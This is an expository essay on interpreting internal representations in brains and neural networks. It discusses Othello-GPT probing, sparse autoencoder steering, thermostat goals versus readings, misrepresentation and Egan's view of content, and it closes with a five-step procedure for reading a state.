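A rat looking for food in a maze may have easily readable information about the texture of the walls, but this would only be useful for climbing out. Activity in its retina contains useful information about objects, but in a form that needs much more processing. Decoding can help with the first three questions. The fourth, whether the brain uses the information, usually calls for an intervention. When researchers alter activity in MT, monkeys change their judgements about which way a field of dots is moving, so the brain uses activity in MT even though V1 was easier to decode.

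Not everyone needs to answer the fourth question. As Baker and colleagues point out, someone building a brain-controlled robot arm mainly needs signals a computer can decode. But to explain how the brain moves the body's own arm, a researcher has to find out which signals the brain uses.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes similar tests for networks. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. For the network to contain a world model, a simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to convert its internal state into a simplified description of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could compute most of the position itself. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases.

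| Condition | What it requires | A vacuum cleaner that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the position straight from the input | A beacon already supplies the position |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets the position from the output | The network's job is to report its position |
| Causal | The position predicts some aspect of the output, including after somebody changes it | The motor commands never depend on the position |

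One of their real examples is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron doesn't determine every character, so it is a causal model of only one aspect of the output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for local world models, which work only for some inputs. Their definition is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues because the model has to represent only the present state of the world, not what each action would do.

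### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-studied case of a first reading that later work corrected involves the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move from only the list of squares played. They didn't give it the rules or train it to win. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its success.

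They then trained probes, small classifiers that read facts from a network's internal state, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the same network with probes that classified discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white.

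| Labels for each square | Kind of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Algebra shows why the linear probes for colour failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and classifies the disc as black if the total is positive and white if it is negative. The totals for the two black cases are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which average *c*. The totals for the two white cases are *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also average *c*. The probe could get all four cases right only if *c* were both positive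 and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can classify every case correctly by multiplying *m* by *t*.

The network's purpose explains why it would use "mine" and "theirs". Suppose a row starts with a black disc, two white discs and an empty square. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white discs, but nothing in this row makes the move legal for White. On Black's turn the row is "mine, theirs, theirs, empty", and on White's it is "theirs, mine, mine, empty". The network can then use one rule for both players, that a move is legal if it traps a line of "theirs" between two of "mine". With colours, it would need a separate version of the rule for each player. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seems obvious only in hindsight.

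The first reading was right about the content, since the network describes the present board, but its main mistake was about form. The network's state also includes whose turn it is, or no probe could recover the colours. The description by colour and the description by ownership can therefore each be calculated from the other, just as the brain could calculate a mug's position relative to the hand from its position relative to a plate. But anyone who applied the label "black" to the part of the state that marks a disc as "mine" would also get the aspect wrong, because that part tracks ownership and the label would be false on every one of White's turns.

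Both teams checked that the network uses its representation of the board. They altered the internal state as if one disc had been flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors. The first team's nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12, and simply adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" reduced it to 0.10. Since the two methods worked almost equally well, researchers can use a successful intervention to confirm that a system uses some information and still be wrong about the form it takes.

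Not every feature of the board meets the conditions for a world model. A square stays occupied once somebody has played there, so a weighted sum of the moves is enough to determine whether it is empty, and the network did not have to "learn" this in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define. The distinction between "mine" and "theirs" is a better candidate. It is also emergent because, as Vafa and colleagues note, different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output does not always determine the board.

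According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the network usually updates its internal board first and then uses it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found exceptions in the second half of the game, when the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a shortcut at that stage, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But altering the internal board still changed its predictions, so it seems to use both methods. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board's layout in seven other language models that they trained on the game.

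### Features that respond and features that produce

In large language models, the parts of the internal state that respond to a word are often not the parts that cause the model to produce it. Researchers study these states with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They usually name a feature after the text that activates it, then try to steer the model by amplifying that feature.

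*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use a list of the 20 words or word fragments that the feature would promote most if it fed directly into the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating text fragments that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely a listed word becomes when researchers amplify the feature after a neutral phrase.

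| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of amplifying it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Primary", in an early layer | 0.82 | 0.000005 | At high strength, the model repeats "school" |
| "Hair", in a late layer | 0 | 0.81 | At the best strength, the model writes fluently about a girl's hair |

Among 6,800 features sampled from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored highly on both. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and discarding them raised the average number of listed words in each steered text from 0.5–0.6 to about 1.

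Arad and colleagues report that selecting features in this way makes steering two to three times better than in results another team had published. In their own tests, a combined score for steering rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (21%). They studied one family of models, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several methods and tasks, that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

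A low output score doesn't mean the model ignores a feature. When the researchers amplified "primary", the model continued as if it had just read that word, and "school" often follows "primary". Later layers seem to use this feature as a description of the text so far. The "hair" feature is harder to classify. It could mean "the next word is probably *hair*" or "write *hair*". A network that only predicts text needs the first, but when someone uses it to write, the same state also produces the word, which makes it rather like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

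### Mistaking a goal for a description

Decoding cannot distinguish descriptive from directive content, because a successful controller makes the world match its goals. Suppose a homeowner sets a different temperature each day and the furnace always brings the room to it. The thermostat's reading and its set-point will both match the room's temperature almost perfectly, so a researcher could decode that temperature from either. The reading and the set-point behave differently when something disturbs the room or changes either of them directly.

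| What happens | The reading | The set-point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone opens a window and the room cools | Falls with the room | Stays the same |
| A researcher adds 3 degrees to the state | The room ends up 3 degrees cooler | The room ends up 3 degrees warmer |

Adding 3 degrees to the reading cools the room because the thermostat then turns the furnace off too soon. A researcher who confused the reading with the target temperature would get the opposite of the effect they wanted. They would also expect the wrong things to change the state. Holding a warm cloth against the sensor changes the reading but not the target temperature.

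Researchers could make the same mistake with a network. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, notes that AI alignment researchers would like to read a system's goals from its internal states. If they mistook a goal for a belief, they might expect the system to give it up on learning that it isn't true. They also can't assume that every state that produces an outcome is a goal, since some are only triggers by Ward's test.

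### When a cow activates the horse detector

The dialogue is mainly about a different difficulty, how to tell when a network has misrepresented something. Suppose a state in a network becomes active for 95 out of 100 pictures of horses, for 15 pictures of cows at night, and for nothing else. We would like to say that the state represents horses and that the network mistook 15 cows for horses. But a researcher who chooses whichever label best matches the activity will choose "horse or cow at night" over "horse", and under that label the network was right about the cows.

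A method that looks only for the best correlation will treat a system's mistakes as part of what its states represent. Cummins made a similar complaint about theories that let a chess machine's errors count as perfect play in a different game. A researcher using such a method might also decide that a state has several unrelated meanings when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong.

Wentworth and Petersen answer by asking what training optimised the state to do. This applies Millikan's idea of a proper function to training instead of evolution. If training shaped a state to be active when horses are present, its activity in response to a cow is an error. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this is the right account, but offers it as proof that the problem is not hopeless.

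It is harder to apply to a state deep inside a network, because training usually scores only the final output. Petersen is also unsure what to make of a language model that writes that Santa Claus exists. The sentence is false, but the model may have predicted the next words well, which is what its training rewarded.

One reader of the dialogue suggests looking at what the system expects next. If it confidently predicts that a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, it was wrong. If it gives equal chances to brown fur and to black and white patches, then perhaps the state meant "horse or cow". This test doesn't need history, but it assumes we can already read the system's expectations.

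### Is the method circular?

We often don't know a system's purpose. If we infer it from a state's activity and effects, and then use it to interpret the same activity and effects, we may only be confirming our own guess.

Much of the evidence about a trained network's purpose is independent of the internal states we want to read. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win, and its designers knew this before anyone examined its internal states. Biologists can gather similar evidence about animals by studying what a behaviour achieves in the wild and by comparing related species.

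Where such evidence is missing, a guess about purpose can still be tested if it leads to new predictions. The reading "mine and theirs" came from one set of games, but it also implied how altering the state would change the network's moves, and those predictions could have failed. The reasoning would be circular only if the reading had no support beyond the evidence that suggested it.

This reply has limits. Knowing what a whole network is for doesn't tell us what each part is for, and some parts may be by-products, like the thumping noise a heart makes. What counts as useful also depends on how we describe the task. Information about wall texture is useless to a rat whose task is to follow the maze, but may be valuable if its task is to find food by any route. Purposes can also change. Baker and colleagues mention a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now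 represents written words in people who can read. Purpose therefore works best as a source of hypotheses, most of which need further tests.

### Does the interpreter supply the content?

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan questions whether there is one correct content for these tests to find. Her main example is a filter in Marr's theory of vision, which takes in light intensities and calculates how sharply they change across an image. Its mathematical content, the numbers that go in and come out, would be the same if the filter were part of an ear. But to explain how we see, theorists describe the states that such calculations produce as representing edges. Egan calls this second kind of content cognitive and regards it as a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain.

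Egan imagines an identical visual system on a planet where light behaves differently, so that its states track shadows instead of edges. A textbook for both planets could accurately say that the system represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers on each planet would find it less helpful than a book about edges or shadows. Egan thinks that this kind of convenience partly determines which content we assign, and that looking for the single correct content of the frog's signal is rather futile.

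If Egan is right, content depends on the interpreter's purposes as well as the system's. Interpreters still cannot assign content freely, since Egan also insists that a state has cognitive content only because the system uses it in a way that helps with the task. On this view, the width of a thermostat's case cannot represent the temperature to the thermostat, even if that reading would suit an interpreter, because the thermostat does not use the width to control the temperature.

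An intervention also has the same effect whatever the interpreter's interests. Whether someone cares about comfort or fuel bills, raising the set-point warms the room and raising the reading cools it. Egan can accept this, because these effects belong to the theory of how the device works and not to the gloss. But the effects are enough to justify treating the two states differently, whatever we call them.

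How a network uses a representation can sometimes settle how we should describe it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be subjective. But if later layers divide by the squared distance to get the force, as Newton's law requires, the second description fits what those layers do.

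Egan's argument is stronger when two labels predict the same result for every test anyone could run in the system's normal surroundings. This would be true of "fly" and "food" for a frog in a pond where flies are the only food. Millikan would still choose "food", but a researcher who only wants to predict what the frog will do in that pond can use either label.

### A procedure for reading a state

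These arguments suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to know what a state represents:

1. **Find the consumers.** Trace which parts of the system receive the state and what they help the system to do. Note what is already known about its design, training or evolution, before decoding anything. If no other part depends on the state, there is no point in asking what it represents to the system.

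2. **Test by intervention.** Change the state and check whether behaviour changes in the particular way that the proposed reading predicts. General damage proves little, since harming almost any part may make a system worse. A single failed attempt doesn't prove that the state is unused either. Nanda and colleagues had to alter several layers of Othello-GPT at once, perhaps because later layers could still draw on unaltered information. If it isn't possible to reach inside the system, change what it sees. A frog that snaps just as readily at a cardboard worm probably doesn't use the features that the cardboard lacks.

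3. **Compare descriptive and directive readings.** Create a mismatch between the state and the world, and see whether the system revises the state or acts on the world. Some states may do both jobs, so evidence for one reading doesn't automatically rule out the other.

4. **Try several forms.** Describe the same facts relative to the player, the body or the scene, and start with the description that would make the consumer's job easiest. Good decoding can't settle the choice. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded binary numbers from the features of decimal ones, because each system maps systematically onto the other. Look for an operation that would be easy in one form and hard in the other, and test whether the system finds it easy.

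5. **Check the errors.** Collect cases where the system fails, and be suspicious of any reading under which it never makes a mistake. Then find out whether the state was wrong or the consumer misused it. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. Their visual system still contains the information needed to find the cup, but the processes that guide the hand have not yet adjusted to the glasses.
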